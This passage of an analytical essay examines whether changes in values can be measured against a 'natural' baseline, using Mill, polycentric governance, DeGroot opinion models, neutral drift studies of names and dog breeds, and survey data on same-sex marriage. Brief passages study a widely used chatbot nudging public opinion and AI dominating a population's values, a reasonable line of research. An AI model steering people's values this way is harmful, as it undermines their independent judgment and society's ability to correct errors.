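John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic argument for this kind of plurality. Mill credited Europe's continued improvement to its diversity rather than to any superior quality in its peoples. Individuals, classes and nations had followed very different paths, and each would have liked to force the others onto its own. Such attempts rarely succeeded for long, so each eventually benefited from what the others had found. The French historian François Guizot had made a similar case in lectures of 1828. In a passage quoted in *A Diversity of Orders*, he argued that Europe had liberty because its rival principles, such as monarchy and democracy, could not destroy one another.

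Mill also saw that a society could change quickly without being free. He wrote that custom allows change "provided all change together". In his example, everyone had to dress like everyone else, but the fashion could change once or twice a year. He reasoned that people judging for themselves would not all take up the same idea of beauty at one moment and drop it at another. Simultaneous change is a warning sign of control but not proof of it, because random copying can also produce fashions and new evidence can persuade many people at once.

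Mill's historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He contrasted Europe's improvement with China, which he said had stood still for thousands of years, but Chinese government, religion and commerce had changed repeatedly. Even an accurate comparison could not show that diversity caused Europe's improvement, because the two regions differed in many other ways.

### Order without a controller

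The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained how many separate decision-makers can produce an orderly result. *An Introduction to Polycentricity and Governance* (2019) traces the term "polycentric" partly to botany and partly to his account of scientific communities. Scientists choose their own problems but build on each other's results. If they stopped hearing about them, they would soon run out of problems worth solving. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom later applied the idea to government. *Polycentricity* defines a polycentric system as one with many decision centres, each with limited and autonomous powers, under an overarching set of rules.

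The scientists in Polanyi's example influence each other constantly, but each decides what to do with the others' findings. They can reasonably be called independent in this sense. This kind of independence doesn't require a self without influences, so the regress argument is not an objection to it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never does. For example, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By analogy, a company whose assistant advises most of a population could dominate the population's values without ever pushing them in any direction, if nothing would stop it from doing so.

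Several recent works apply similar ideas to AI. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) prefers a decentralised ecosystem, where authority over AI has many sources, to a single system meant to represent every view. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns of a "values chokepoint", where the institution that trains a model builds in one set of values before anyone else can adapt the model. It contrasts decentralised alignment with China's legal requirement that generative AI conform to core socialist values. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that multiple centres of authority make governance more resilient. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, compares cultural diversity to biodiversity as a protection against cascading failure.

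Sahoo also proposes a diversity index that would compare the variety of languages, styles and values in AI output with the variety in human cultural production. It could detect growing uniformity, but it wouldn't show who was in control, because one company could produce content in a hundred styles. The human baseline would also shift as people used AI in their own work.

### The effective number of sources

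A measure of control has to count sources and allow for their unequal strength. Suppose we can give each source i a weight wᵢ, its share of the total influence on some value, so that the weights add up to 1. The effective number of sources is

N = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. Ten equal sources each have a weight of 0.1, so the sum is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and N is 10. If one source has a weight of 0.5 and nine others share the rest equally, the sum is 0.25 + 9 × (0.5/9)² ≈ 0.278, and N is about 3.6. As long as one source has half of the influence, N stays below 4 no matter how many others share the other half.

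The measure covers only influence that sources actually exercise, so it doesn't capture Pettit's concern. Ten equally influential newspapers might disagree about everything while one company owns the only printing press and could shut any of them down. N would still be 10 until the company used that power.

### Where the weights come from

Audience figures are a poor guide to the weights because influence also travels indirectly. A newspaper with few readers may matter a great deal if they are all teachers. The statistician Morris DeGroot's model of repeated averaging handles this. Each person starts with an opinion, expressed as a number, and at each step replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions they pay attention to, possibly including their own. If T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and x(t) is the list of opinions at time t, then

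x(t + 1) = T x(t)

If everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of attention, and the pattern of attention doesn't make opinions cycle forever, all opinions converge on the same weighted average of the original opinions. The weights depend only on the network, and a person's opinion gets more weight when influential people listen to them.

Consider an invented society in which people rate the importance of obedience from 0 to 10. The public's average rating is P = 4 and a broadcaster's is B = 10. At each step, people give the broadcaster a weight of b = 0.1 and divide the rest evenly among the population. The broadcaster gives the public's average a weight of d = 0.1 and otherwise keeps its own view. After one step, P is 4.6 and B is 9.4. The broadcaster's long-run influence, s, has to satisfy sd = (1 − s)b, because only then does the combination sB + (1 − s)P stay constant from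 step to step. This gives

s = b / (b + d)

With both weights at 0.1, the broadcaster has half of the long-run influence and everyone ends up at 7. If it listens to the public less, with d = 0.02, its influence rises to 83% and everyone ends up at 9. N falls from about 4 to 1.4, however large the population is, even though people still give the broadcaster only a tenth of their attention at each step.

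Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when this process leads a large society to the truth. They assumed that each person starts with the true answer plus an independent error that averages zero. They call a society "wise" if everyone's opinion gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the population grows. They proved that a society is wise if and only if the influence of its most influential person shrinks to zero, since otherwise that person's error continues to affect everyone's opinion however large the population becomes.

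They also identified patterns that prevent wisdom. In one, a small group, such as the broadcaster, keeps a substantial share of everybody's attention, directly or through others, no matter how large the society becomes. Wisdom is assured if small groups don't receive vastly more attention than they give, and if they pay enough attention to the rest of society.

The effective number of sources, N, fits this result because it grows without limit exactly when the largest weight, s₁, shrinks to zero. The reason is that the sum of squared weights lies between s₁² and s₁. If the initial errors all have the same variance σ², the final opinion has variance σ²/N. N is therefore the number of equally weighted, independent opinions whose average would be just as accurate.

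Questions of value may have no true answer, in which case the theorem's notion of wisdom doesn't apply to them, but the weights still show whose starting views prevailed. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, applies the model to matters of taste, such as how good Taylor Swift's music is. A more serious limitation is that the basic model keeps everyone's weights fixed and, in a connected society, ends in complete agreement, which real societies don't reach. The model is therefore better for tracing indirect influence than for predicting what people will believe.

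The model also assumes that everyone begins with an opinion. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* extends the model to include people who begin without one. In this version, a source's influence depends largely on how many of these people first hear about the subject from that source. Children have no view on most moral questions, so parents and schools could have far more influence than a survey of adults' reading habits would suggest.

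### Monopolies in the past

If natural change requires many competing influences, much of the past change in values was unnatural, because much of the influence came from monopolies. The serf who learned obedience had one lord and one church, and many states have since controlled schooling.

Defenders can accept this because they are proposing a standard, not describing how societies usually work. They can say that the serf's values were not formed naturally, which is more sensible than calling whatever the lord taught natural. But they can then no longer cite the past, or societies without AI, as examples of natural change without checking how concentrated influence was in each case.

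They also have to decide whose influences to count. On a continent of ten equal countries, each with a single church that tolerates no dissent, N is 10 for the continent as a whole but 1 for each inhabitant. Mill and Guizot often praised diversity across a continent, which does little for a person who can't leave their country. If everyone instead follows the same ten sources, N is 10 for each person, but the whole population may come to think alike, as Mill feared when he complained that people now "read the same things".

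This matters for proposals to adapt AI to different communities, such as the one in *Positive Alignment* for intermediary institutions to customise models for the groups they serve. If the elders customised Ruth's assistant, she would hear from them in one more way, even though the world would have one more kind of AI. For her, plurality would mean being able to use another assistant without being punished for it.

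### Attention and merit

Competition doesn't necessarily favour good ideas. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that cultural evolution has no built-in ethical constraints. Some ideas spread because they benefit the people who hold them, while others exploit psychological weaknesses. In the past, practices that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when the community failed, but this limited only the worst harm. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken if AI systems can sustain an idea without human support.

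Favoring popular sources can also reduce plurality. According to *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023), a society becomes less wise as people give more weight to those with many connections. Suppose one of ten sources has twice the audience of each of the others. If influence is proportional to audience, N is about 9.3. If it is proportional to the square of audience, because people trust popular sources more, N falls to about 6.8.

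The best reply is that competition needs rules. Tarko (2015), in *Polycentric Governance*, accepts that many orders arising without central direction are neither productive nor sustainable. He reserves "polycentric" for the productive ones, in which independent centres share rules that limit free riding and harm to others. In science, for example, researchers are supposed to judge a finding by whether others can reproduce it, not by how many people like it.

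Moral questions have no equally accepted test, so the reply works less well for them. People who disagree about divorce could still agree to ban fabricated evidence and hidden sponsorship. Such rules would reduce deception, but an honest bad argument could still beat a good one by being more entertaining. Whoever writes and enforces the rules also gains influence. Friedrich Hayek thought useful rules often evolve without a designer, but somebody still has to enforce them.

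### Sources that move together

Ten newspapers may look independent but all reprint the same agency's reports. Golub and Jackson acknowledge that the people in their model don't correct for hearing the same information repeatedly. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds that when naive people form views one after another, the earliest have too much influence on the eventual consensus.

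Dependence can reduce the effective number of sources drastically. If k equally weighted sources have errors with the same variance, and the correlation between any two of them is r, the effective number becomes

N = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten sources and a correlation of 0.5, N is only 1.8. Adding more sources could not raise it above 2 unless they were less correlated.

AI could create this kind of dependence if many writers and editors relied on the same few models. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that AI can replace many ways of understanding the world with one, even when it produces many outputs and serves many users. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a related conclusion by adding an AI system to DeGroot's model. The system learns from people's beliefs and returns a combined answer to them, much like the adviser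 in the lock-in model. If it retrains too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of societies. Local systems, each trained on a group that knows about a particular topic, improve learning in the model. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

Defenders can correct the count by grouping sources that share an owner, a supplier or an AI model, and using the adjusted N. This is the right response, but it requires knowing why sources agree. Ten doctors who independently read the evidence will all say that smoking causes cancer, and treating them as one doctor would be a mistake. An investigator could look at how other sources react when one changes its position. If a news agency corrects a story and ten newspapers change theirs within the hour without checking the correction, they were depending on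 the agency. Separating shared reasons from shared control is harder for values, because two editors who come to accept divorce may have been persuaded by the same argument or by each other.

### Whether the result is good

Many competing influences can still produce cruel values. If ten preachers independently conclude that the village should shun a family, the family still suffers. Averaging people's views cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't reduce a prejudice that everyone shares, however many people contribute.

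Plurality can also leave minorities with less than their share of influence. Suppose a minority makes up 33% of the population, and each person is three times as likely to have a link with a member of their own group as with a member of the other group. In the version of DeGroot's model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the minority then has only 26% of the long-run influence, even without any AI.

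Mill replied that diversity helps people discover mistakes. He accepted that some differences would be "for the worse", but thought that people first notice the faults in their own way of life by seeing how others live. A society with one source of values may never find out that it is wrong, whereas a villager who disagrees with the ten preachers can at least look for another. This is a good reason to value plurality, but open competition only makes correction possible. It doesn't guarantee correction, which may come too late to help the family.

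### Whether "natural" still does any work

Unlike the relative baseline, the proposal can count an influence as a problem even if it was there before the AI system. If a television channel supplied 70% of the influence on Bob's views, N could be no more than about 2, so the channel would count as a problem. The proposal also explains why people might accept a change produced by thousands of separate conversations but object to an equally large change caused by one company.

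However, this standard doesn't identify a course that values would have taken. Two societies with ten equal influences each could end up with opposite views on divorce, and both changes would count as natural. A developer could use the standard to check the conditions under which values change, but not to calculate how far values have strayed from a natural course. Someone would also have to choose a threshold, because the formula doesn't determine whether an N of 3.6 is enough.

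Plurality also has little to do with leaving things alone. A government that breaks up a media monopoly intervenes deliberately, yet by this standard it makes later changes in values more natural. If it left the monopoly in place, values would continue to change unnaturally without any new interference. Defenders of this view could instead call the changes they favour "uncontrolled" or "open to challenge", and would lose only the misleading suggestion that plurality arises by itself.

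## Whether undirected cultural change exists

Some people who speak of natural change mean that values drift at random when nobody is influencing them. The five views differ on whether this happens to any significant extent. If human psychology favors certain values, chance should matter little. If change is natural whenever no one controls it, random drift would be a clear example. Geneticists long ago worked out what change by chance alone looks like, and researchers have since used their mathematics to look for it in names, pottery, dog breeds and grammar.

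### The neutral model

Geneticists call the standard version the Wright–Fisher model. N people each hold one of two views. At every step, each person copies someone picked at random from the previous step, and several people may copy the same person. If a share p of the population holds a view, each person has a probability p of holding it at the next step. The expected share is therefore still p, and the expected change is zero. The actual share varies around p with a variance of

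p(1 − p)/N

Suppose 20 people in a village of 100 think that eating meat is wrong. The variance of their share after one step is 0.2 × 0.8/100 = 0.0016, so the standard deviation is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The number who object to meat will then usually be between 16 and 24. In a town of 10,000 with the same starting share, the standard deviation would be only 0.4 percentage points.

These movements accumulate, because each step starts from wherever the last one ended. After t steps the variance is

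p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/N)^t]

For the village, this gives a standard deviation of about 20 points after 30 steps. If nobody introduces a new view, the process ends only when everyone agrees. The minority view's expected share never changes, and the only possible final shares are 0 and 1, so its chance of taking over equals its initial share, 0.2. One in five such villages would end up unanimously against eating meat without anyone having argued for that view.

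Most cultural traits have more than two variants, and people invent new ones. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) therefore uses a model in which each person, at each step, invents a variant with probability μ instead of copying one. In a population of N people, the chance that two people picked at random share a variant is then 1/(1 + 2Nμ). With 250 people and an average of one invention per step, Nμ is 1 and the chance is one in three. A few variants become very common while most stay rare, and the common ones spread through imitation and luck, not because they are better.

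The neutral model predicts how large changes will typically be, but not their direction. Its best single forecast of a society's values in 30 years is the society's current values, with a range of other possible outcomes around them. Even if values did drift neutrally, there would be no single natural course to use as a baseline for comparison with the observed one.

### Names, pottery, patents and dogs

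The first tests of neutral models in culture compared the variety of objects in a collection with the variety that random copying would produce. According to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, the archaeologist Neiman introduced this method in a study of decorated pottery from southern Illinois. He treated a match as a sign of drift and a mismatch as a sign of selection.

Baby names became the best-known example. In *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change* (2003), Hahn and Bentley studied the 1,000 most common American names for each sex in each decade of the twentieth century. Individual names rose and fell. Mildred was the ninth most popular girls' name in the 1900s and had left the list by the 1990s, when Ashley was first. Yet the overall distribution, with a few very common names and many rare ones, was almost the same in every decade. Simulated random copying reproduced it very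 closely. Hahn and Bentley also followed 99 boys' names that were new to the list in the 1910s. The names' average frequency stayed about the same while the differences between them grew, as the neutral model predicts.

Bentley and colleagues found similar patterns in pottery from early farming settlements near Bonn. Over more than 400 years, the number of decorative motifs in use rose and fell with the number of occupied houses, as random copying would produce. The random-copying model fitted patents less well. It could not reproduce how often later patents cited earlier ones, perhaps because the patent office requires applicants to cite relevant work, but it did better at predicting how the pattern differed between technologies.

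*Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) found that drift also accounted for the distribution of popularity among American dog breeds in each of the previous 50 years. But some breeds changed in popularity far more than the drift model predicted.

### Films and dog breeds

Ghirlanda, Acerbi and Herzog (2014), in *Dog Movie Stars and Dog Breed Popularity*, identified a cause of some of these shifts. They could not simply count registrations before and after a film, because film-makers might choose breeds that are already becoming popular. They compared trends instead. If registrations changed by an average of b a year in the n years before a film and by a a year in the n years after it, and p is the average number of registrations a year over the whole period, the film's effect is

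T = 100 × (a − b)/p

Registrations of Labrador retrievers, for example, were growing by 452 a year before *The Incredible Journey* came out in 1963 and by 2,223 a year afterwards. The difference of 1,771 is about 13% of the breed's average of 13,483 registrations a year, so T is about 13.

Across 29 films, the average effect was positive over one, two, five and ten years. For the ten films with the largest effects, owners registered over 800,000 more dogs in the following decade than earlier trends predicted. Films with more viewers on their opening weekend had larger effects. About a third of the breeds had been losing popularity before the film, and these gained as much as the others, so the results are unlikely to reflect only trends that were already speeding up. However, the study was observational, and a film's apparent effect may include the effects of its sequels. Collie registrations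 rose from 2,331 in 1943, when the first Lassie film appeared, to 20,006 a decade later, according to The Conversation, but the studio released several more Lassie films in that time.

The drift study and the film study used overlapping records from the American Kennel Club. The overall distribution of popularity fit the neutral model even though films had made particular breeds more popular for up to ten years. One film can make collies more popular and another can do the same for Dalmatians while the number of common and rare breeds stays much the same. A good fit between a distribution and the neutral model therefore does not rule out directed causes.

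The film-makers probably did not intend to sell collies, so a cause can favour one variant without anyone planning the result. There was also some feedback from breed popularity to films, which tended to feature breeds that had been gaining popularity over the previous ten years.

### Why names are not neutral after all

Changes over time provide a stricter test of drift than a distribution does, and first names fail it. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) examined 1,000 Norwegian first names over about 120 years. The distribution of popularity fitted the drift model almost perfectly, but individual names rose and fell in smooth curves that lasted for decades, with only small random fluctuations. Norwegian surnames, which children usually inherit, behaved much more like drift.

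Kessler and colleagues attribute the curves to a delay. Parents judge a name's popularity from the people they know, who were named 5 to 40 years earlier, so they keep choosing a name after it has become more common among babies than they would like. Later parents then abandon it. The habit of naming children after dead relatives can revive the name generations later. On this account, names change in a direction that nobody sets, so the change is undirected in the everyday sense but is not neutral drift.

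They found only five sudden jumps that chance could not explain. Three followed royal births, and one, for a name meaning "peace", came at the end of the Second World War. They conclude that outside events rarely affect names. This is convincing for sudden effects, but their method fits a smooth curve to each name and treats the curve as the name's own dynamics. If a television series gradually made a name popular over ten years, the method would count that rise as part of the name's own dynamics.

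Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, measured how a baby name's popularity affects its later growth. Selection is frequency-dependent when people's tendency to copy a variant depends on how common it already is. In American records covering 245 million people since 1935, names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by 1.4% a year on average, while names given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6%. The chance of finding such a pattern under neutral copying was less than 1 in 10,000. France, Norway and the Netherlands showed similar patterns. Biblical names had an additional advantage at every level of popularity, and made up nearly 40% of the most common names but 2% of the rarest.

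Other preferences are more local. *Signatures of geography, climate and foliage on given names of baby girls* reports that the name April is relatively most popular in southern American states, where spring comes early, and Autumn in northern states and states with many deciduous trees.

These results weaken the case for neutral change in values. Names are free and few are more useful than others, so they should be among the best candidates for neutral copying. Moral views affect how people treat each other, and people give reasons for them. If even names are subject to selection, views on divorce probably are too. The pattern found in names may not carry over to values, though, because parents often avoid a name because it is common, whereas people often follow a norm because others do.

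### Deliberate choices that look random

Popes choose their names carefully, often to honour a predecessor. Leo XIV, for instance, said he wished to continue in the path of Leo XIII. Lappo and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, tested the names of all 265 popes against a model in which each pope copies a random predecessor or, occasionally, invents a name. The test is informative from the 44th pope onwards, which gives 222 versions of the list, one ending with each pope. Random copying was consistent with 83 of them. In the other 139, popes had favoured common names more than the model allows.

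So careful decisions can produce a sequence that looks random. Each pope had reasons for his choice, but these favored different names and largely cancelled out. The reasons became visible in the sequence when many popes wanted the same thing. From 1046 to 1144, 13 of 17 popes were the second to use their name, perhaps because they wanted to recall the early Church and distance themselves from a recent period full of Johns and Benedicts. Lappo and Rosenberg's test detects an unusual preference for rare names around this time.

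The same could happen with values. If a hundred organisations campaign for a hundred different causes, the overall pattern of change may be close to neutral even though every change had a sponsor. Bentley and colleagues mention a related problem from genetics, where selection that keeps changing direction often cannot be distinguished from drift. A government that promoted large families for ten years and small ones for the next ten might leave a record that resembles random fluctuation.

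### What "neutral" means

Neutrality means only that no variant has an advantage, not that people are free of influence. It also applies only to the variants people choose between. Bentley and colleagues point out that the names in use may be neutral even though a newly imagined name would not be. Suppose a government bans every position on marriage except two, and people then copy those two at random. Researchers who studied the two remaining positions would find neutral drift, although censorship had determined which positions survived.

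Neutrality also does not protect a population from influence. Alberto Acerbi, who co-wrote the film study, told The Conversation that films may affect choices such as dog breeds and names because these are "quite 'neutral'", and that this is less true of choices with bigger consequences. If people have little reason to prefer either variant, a slight push can determine which one they choose. Suppose 20% of a large population hold a view (odds of 0.25), and a widely used chatbot raises those odds by 5% at every step. After 30 steps the odds are 0.25 × 1.05³⁰, or about 1.08, so 52% hold the view. Without the chatbot, the share would have stayed near 20%.

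### Testing a series for selection

Researchers need a way to tell such a push from chance. Geneticists devised the Frequency Increment Test for this purpose, and linguists have applied it to grammar. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, explain how it works. If v_i is a variant's share at time t_i, the test converts each change into

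Y_i = (v_i − v_{i−1}) / √(2v_{i−1}(1 − v_{i−1})(t_i − t_{i−1}))

Chance moves shares more when they are near 50% and when more time passes, and the denominator corrects for this. A rise from 20% to 24% in one step gives a Y of 0.071, and so does a rise from 50% to 55%. Under drift, the values of Y should average about zero. If the average is further from zero than chance would usually produce, the test rejects drift. Researchers can use the test without knowing N, but it assumes that N is constant, that the values of Y follow a normal distribution, and that shares stay well away from 0 and 100%.

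*Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016) applied the test to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, using American texts from 1810 to 2009, and rejected drift for six of them. For four of the six, the irregular form was gaining, as when "snuck" replaced "sneaked", although linguists had generally expected verbs to become more regular. At a threshold of 5%, the test would reject drift for about two of the 36 verbs by chance even if all of them were drifting, so one or two of the six may be false alarms.

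They also studied the rise of "do" in sentences such as "You did not ask", which replaced "You asked not". They found selection in negative statements and commands but could not reject drift in questions, where the change began. They suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that people then favoured it elsewhere for consistency. Chance and selection could plausibly work together in this way, but failing to reject drift does not show that drift occurred, and there were only 513 negative questions to study. They found selection at both stages of a third change, from "Ic ne secge" to "I say not".

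The results depend on how researchers divide the texts into periods. Karjus and colleagues repeated the verb analysis with 13 different divisions. With most divisions, they identified between three and seven verbs as under selection, so the general conclusion held, but the verbs varied. "Sneak" passed the threshold in almost every division that put similar numbers of examples in each period, but in none that used periods of equal length. Grouping texts into periods can hide selection or falsely suggest it. Ahern and colleagues show that random fluctuations, once grouped, can produce the smooth S-shaped curve that linguists often take as a sign of selection.

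Karjus and colleagues also describe how, if selection strongly favours one variant and then its rival, the test finds drift over the whole period, though it would find selection in either half. The test would therefore miss a successful campaign to change people's values if an equally successful counter-campaign followed.

Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*, developed a better method. It estimates both N and the strength of selection, s, by finding the values that make the observed series most probable. It also allows for a variant disappearing or taking over completely. When they ran the older test on the 36 verbs with three different period lengths, 30 of the 108 results (27.8%) were unreliable because the changes did not follow a normal distribution. The new method does not assume a normal distribution.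 Using it, they found good evidence of selection in ten verbs, including "burn" and "spill", which Ahern and colleagues had given as examples where drift could explain the change. Some verbs still gave different results with different periods, which may mean that the data cannot show whether selection acted on them.

The method also identified, with good accuracy, when Spain introduced official spelling reforms in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using only the frequencies of the spellings. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect deliberate influence on a culture, but s combines everything that favours a variant. The estimate would be the same whether a spelling spread because a government required it or because it was easier to write, so Guerrero Montero and colleagues needed the historical record to connect the change to the reforms. Similarly, a developer who found selection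 in a series of values would know that something had favoured one side, but not whether it was an AI system, a law or a good argument.

### Support for same-sex marriage

Chance copying can explain little when a large population changes its mind, as American opinion on same-sex marriage shows. When the General Social Survey first asked about it in 1988, 11% of Americans agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry. HeraldNet's *Most Americans support same-sex marriage* reports that support had risen by 45 points, to 56%, about a quarter of a century later. Rosenfeld's *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (2023) describes how the survey's wording later changed by accident, so the earlier figures are the safest to use.

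Suppose that nothing favoured either side and that each of the roughly 200 million American adults in this period copied a random person's view once a year. After 30 years, slightly longer than the rise actually took, the standard deviation in support would be about 0.01 percentage points, so chance would have left support at 11%.

Chance could produce a rise of this size only in a much smaller population. The table gives the approximate probability that support would be 56% or higher after 30 steps.

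| Effective population (N) | Probability of reaching 56% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | Less than one in a million |

The rise would have at least a 5% chance only if N were about 60 or less. This limit depends on how often people copy, because only the ratio of steps to N matters. If people copied monthly instead of yearly, N could be 12 times as large, or about 700. But even yearly copying is a generous assumption, since Kiley and Vaisey found that few adults make lasting changes to their views over four years.

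The effective population, N, measures how much chance affects the outcome. It can be far smaller than the number of people, so even the United States could have an N of a few dozen. Suppose that each year 50 Americans, picked at random, became so prominent that everyone else copied one of them, with equal numbers copying each. If six of the 50 happened to support same-sex marriage one year and nine the next, national support would rise from 12% to 18%. Opinion would fluctuate as much as in a village of 50.

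This N is calculated the same way as the effective number of sources. If a share wᵢ of the population copies person i, and the people copied are a random sample, the variance after one step is p(1 − p) × Σwᵢ², so N is 1/Σwᵢ². Chance copying can therefore produce large, rapid changes only if nearly everyone copies the same few people, which is the concentration of influence that defenders of competing influences object to. Where influence is widely spread, individual accidents cancel out, so a large change in a short time means something favoured one side.

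The odds of support rose from about 0.12 to about 1.27 over 25 years. A modest advantage would have been enough to produce this rise, which requires growth of a little under 10% a year. This calculation rules out neutral drift but doesn't identify the cause. The cause could be the stronger harm and fairness arguments on one side, as moral argument theory holds, but the calculation fits equally well with changes in the law, sympathetic television characters, more people knowing a gay couple, or young adults with different views replacing older ones.

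More recent figures also conflict with random copying. Gallup (2026), whose polls use a different question, found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. According to The Journal's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows*, it had fallen to 65% by May 2026, mostly among Republicans, 37% of whom were in favour. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* put support among Democrats at 88% a year earlier. If people copied others at random from the whole country, both parties would have nearly the same level of support after one round of copying. Random copying within each party would allow them to differ, but with tens of millions of people in each, it could not make them diverge this quickly.

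Chance matters more when few people hold a view. In a large population, a new idea held by one person has a 37% chance of disappearing in a single round of copying, because nobody may copy its holder. An idea that people were 10% more likely to copy would still have a 33% chance of disappearing. Luck may therefore help determine which moral ideas survive long enough to attract a following, and small, isolated communities may drift a long way. Once millions of people hold each of two competing views, chance copying cannot explain a large shift between them.

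## How markets and family structure shaped moral psychology

Moral argument theory traces large shifts in values to people's readiness to accept arguments about harm and fairness. That readiness may itself have historical causes. Some anthropologists and economists argue that trade with strangers and rules against marrying relatives gradually changed how people treat those outside their families. If so, institutions partly produced the psychology offered as a natural baseline, although nobody designed them to do so.

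### Sharing money with strangers

There are two competing theories of why people in large societies cooperate with people they will never meet again. In the first, humans evolved to help relatives and long-standing partners, and extend the same habits to strangers by mistake. In the second, societies developed new norms of fairness towards strangers, which spread because they made wider trade possible. Only the second theory gives a clear reason to expect more fairness where people depend more on markets.

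Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, tested this with 2,148 people in 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya and wage workers in Missouri and Accra. The participants played anonymously for a day's local wage in up to three games:

- In the Dictator Game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the result.
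- In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything.
- In the Third-Party Punishment Game, an onlooker can give up a fifth of their own money to make the divider lose three times that amount.

Henrich and colleagues measured fairness by the share of the stake that a player offered to the other player. They measured market integration as the average percentage of calories that a community's households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. It ranged from 0 among the Hadza to 100 in Missouri and Accra. They also recorded whether each person practised a world religion (Islam or Christianity). The table gives their estimates of how much each factor would raise offers, in percentage points of the stake.

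| Game | Buying all food instead of none | World religion instead of a local one or none | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Ultimatum | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Third-Party Punishment | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Average offers in the Dictator Game ranged from 26% in the least generous population to 47% in the most generous, so a combined difference of 23 points is large. Market integration accounted for 52% of the variation between populations, but all the measured factors together, including market integration, age, income and education, explained only about 10% of the variation in individual offers.

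The religion result disappeared when Henrich and colleagues compared people only within continents, because the few participants without a world religion were very unevenly spread. The researchers call any conclusion about religion tentative. The market result held up in the same comparison. One exception was the Au of New Guinea, who bought only 1% of their calories but still made fairly high offers, as they had in an earlier round of the research. Other things besides markets can therefore make people generous to strangers.

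Willingness to punish depended on community size instead. According to the statistical model, the most common choice in a community of 50 is to punish no offer, while in a community of 5,000 it is to punish any offer below an equal split. Henrich and colleagues suggest that gossip keeps people fair in a small group but fails in a large one. They conclude that experiments in industrial societies should not count as direct evidence of human nature, because the results partly reflect local norms.

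### The Church's marriage rules

Family structure may have had a similar effect. Jonathan Schulz, an economist quoted by the Harvard Gazette (2019), says there is good evidence that Europe's kinship system was once much like those elsewhere. Most Europeans belonged to clans or other large networks of relatives, and many married their cousins. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) argues that the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, broke this system up.

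Around the year 500, the Church began banning certain marriages that families used to maintain alliances, such as a widow's marriage to her dead husband's brother. The list of forbidden relatives then grew, and early in the second millennium it covered in-laws, step-relatives, spiritual kin such as godparents, and blood relatives as distant as sixth cousins. In an idealised population where every couple raises two children and no relatives marry, a person has 4 first cousins but 4,096 sixth cousins. Few people can have known all their sixth cousins, but even a loosely enforced rule would have pushed many to marry outside their village. The Church also opposed arranged marriages and often required newly married couples to set up their own households. It ended legal adoption too, which caused many family lines to die out for lack of an heir.

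By 1500, small independent households were normal in much of Europe. People who could no longer rely on a clan had to find partners and allies among strangers. Schulz and colleagues think they adapted by becoming more individualistic and trusting of strangers, and less obedient and loyal to their own group. They describe the Church as preoccupied with incest, and their theory doesn't require it to have wanted any of these changes.

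To test the theory, they built an index of kinship intensity by averaging five features of a society:

- a preference for marrying cousins
- marriage of one man to several women
- several generations of married relatives living together
- descent through only the mother's or the father's line
- clans that live together or communities whose members marry each other

The information came from an anthropological atlas that describes 1,291 populations, most of them as they were around 1900. As a second measure, the researchers used twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage, which they estimated for Italy, Spain and France from requests for the Pope's permission to marry a cousin. They compared these measures, and the number of centuries a place had spent under the Church before 1500, with 24 psychological and behavioural outcomes, ranging from behaviour in laboratory games to the unpaid parking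 tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York.

Across countries, longer exposure to the Western Church was associated with a more individualistic and impersonal psychology (correlation 0.63). It also accounted for 62% of the variation in cousin marriage. Exposure to the Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church and never banned cousin marriage as broadly, had no clear relationship with psychology after controlling for geography. But countries also differ in wealth, government and much else, so these correlations are weak evidence of causation.

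Comparing regions within the same country removes many of those differences. Among 440 European regions, an extra thousand years under the Western Church was associated with changes of 0.09 to 0.18 standard deviations in individualism, conformity, trust and belief in other people's fairness. These are small differences between individuals, but they did not shrink when Schulz and colleagues controlled for religiosity and denomination. This suggests that they did not come mainly from deliberate moral instruction by churches.

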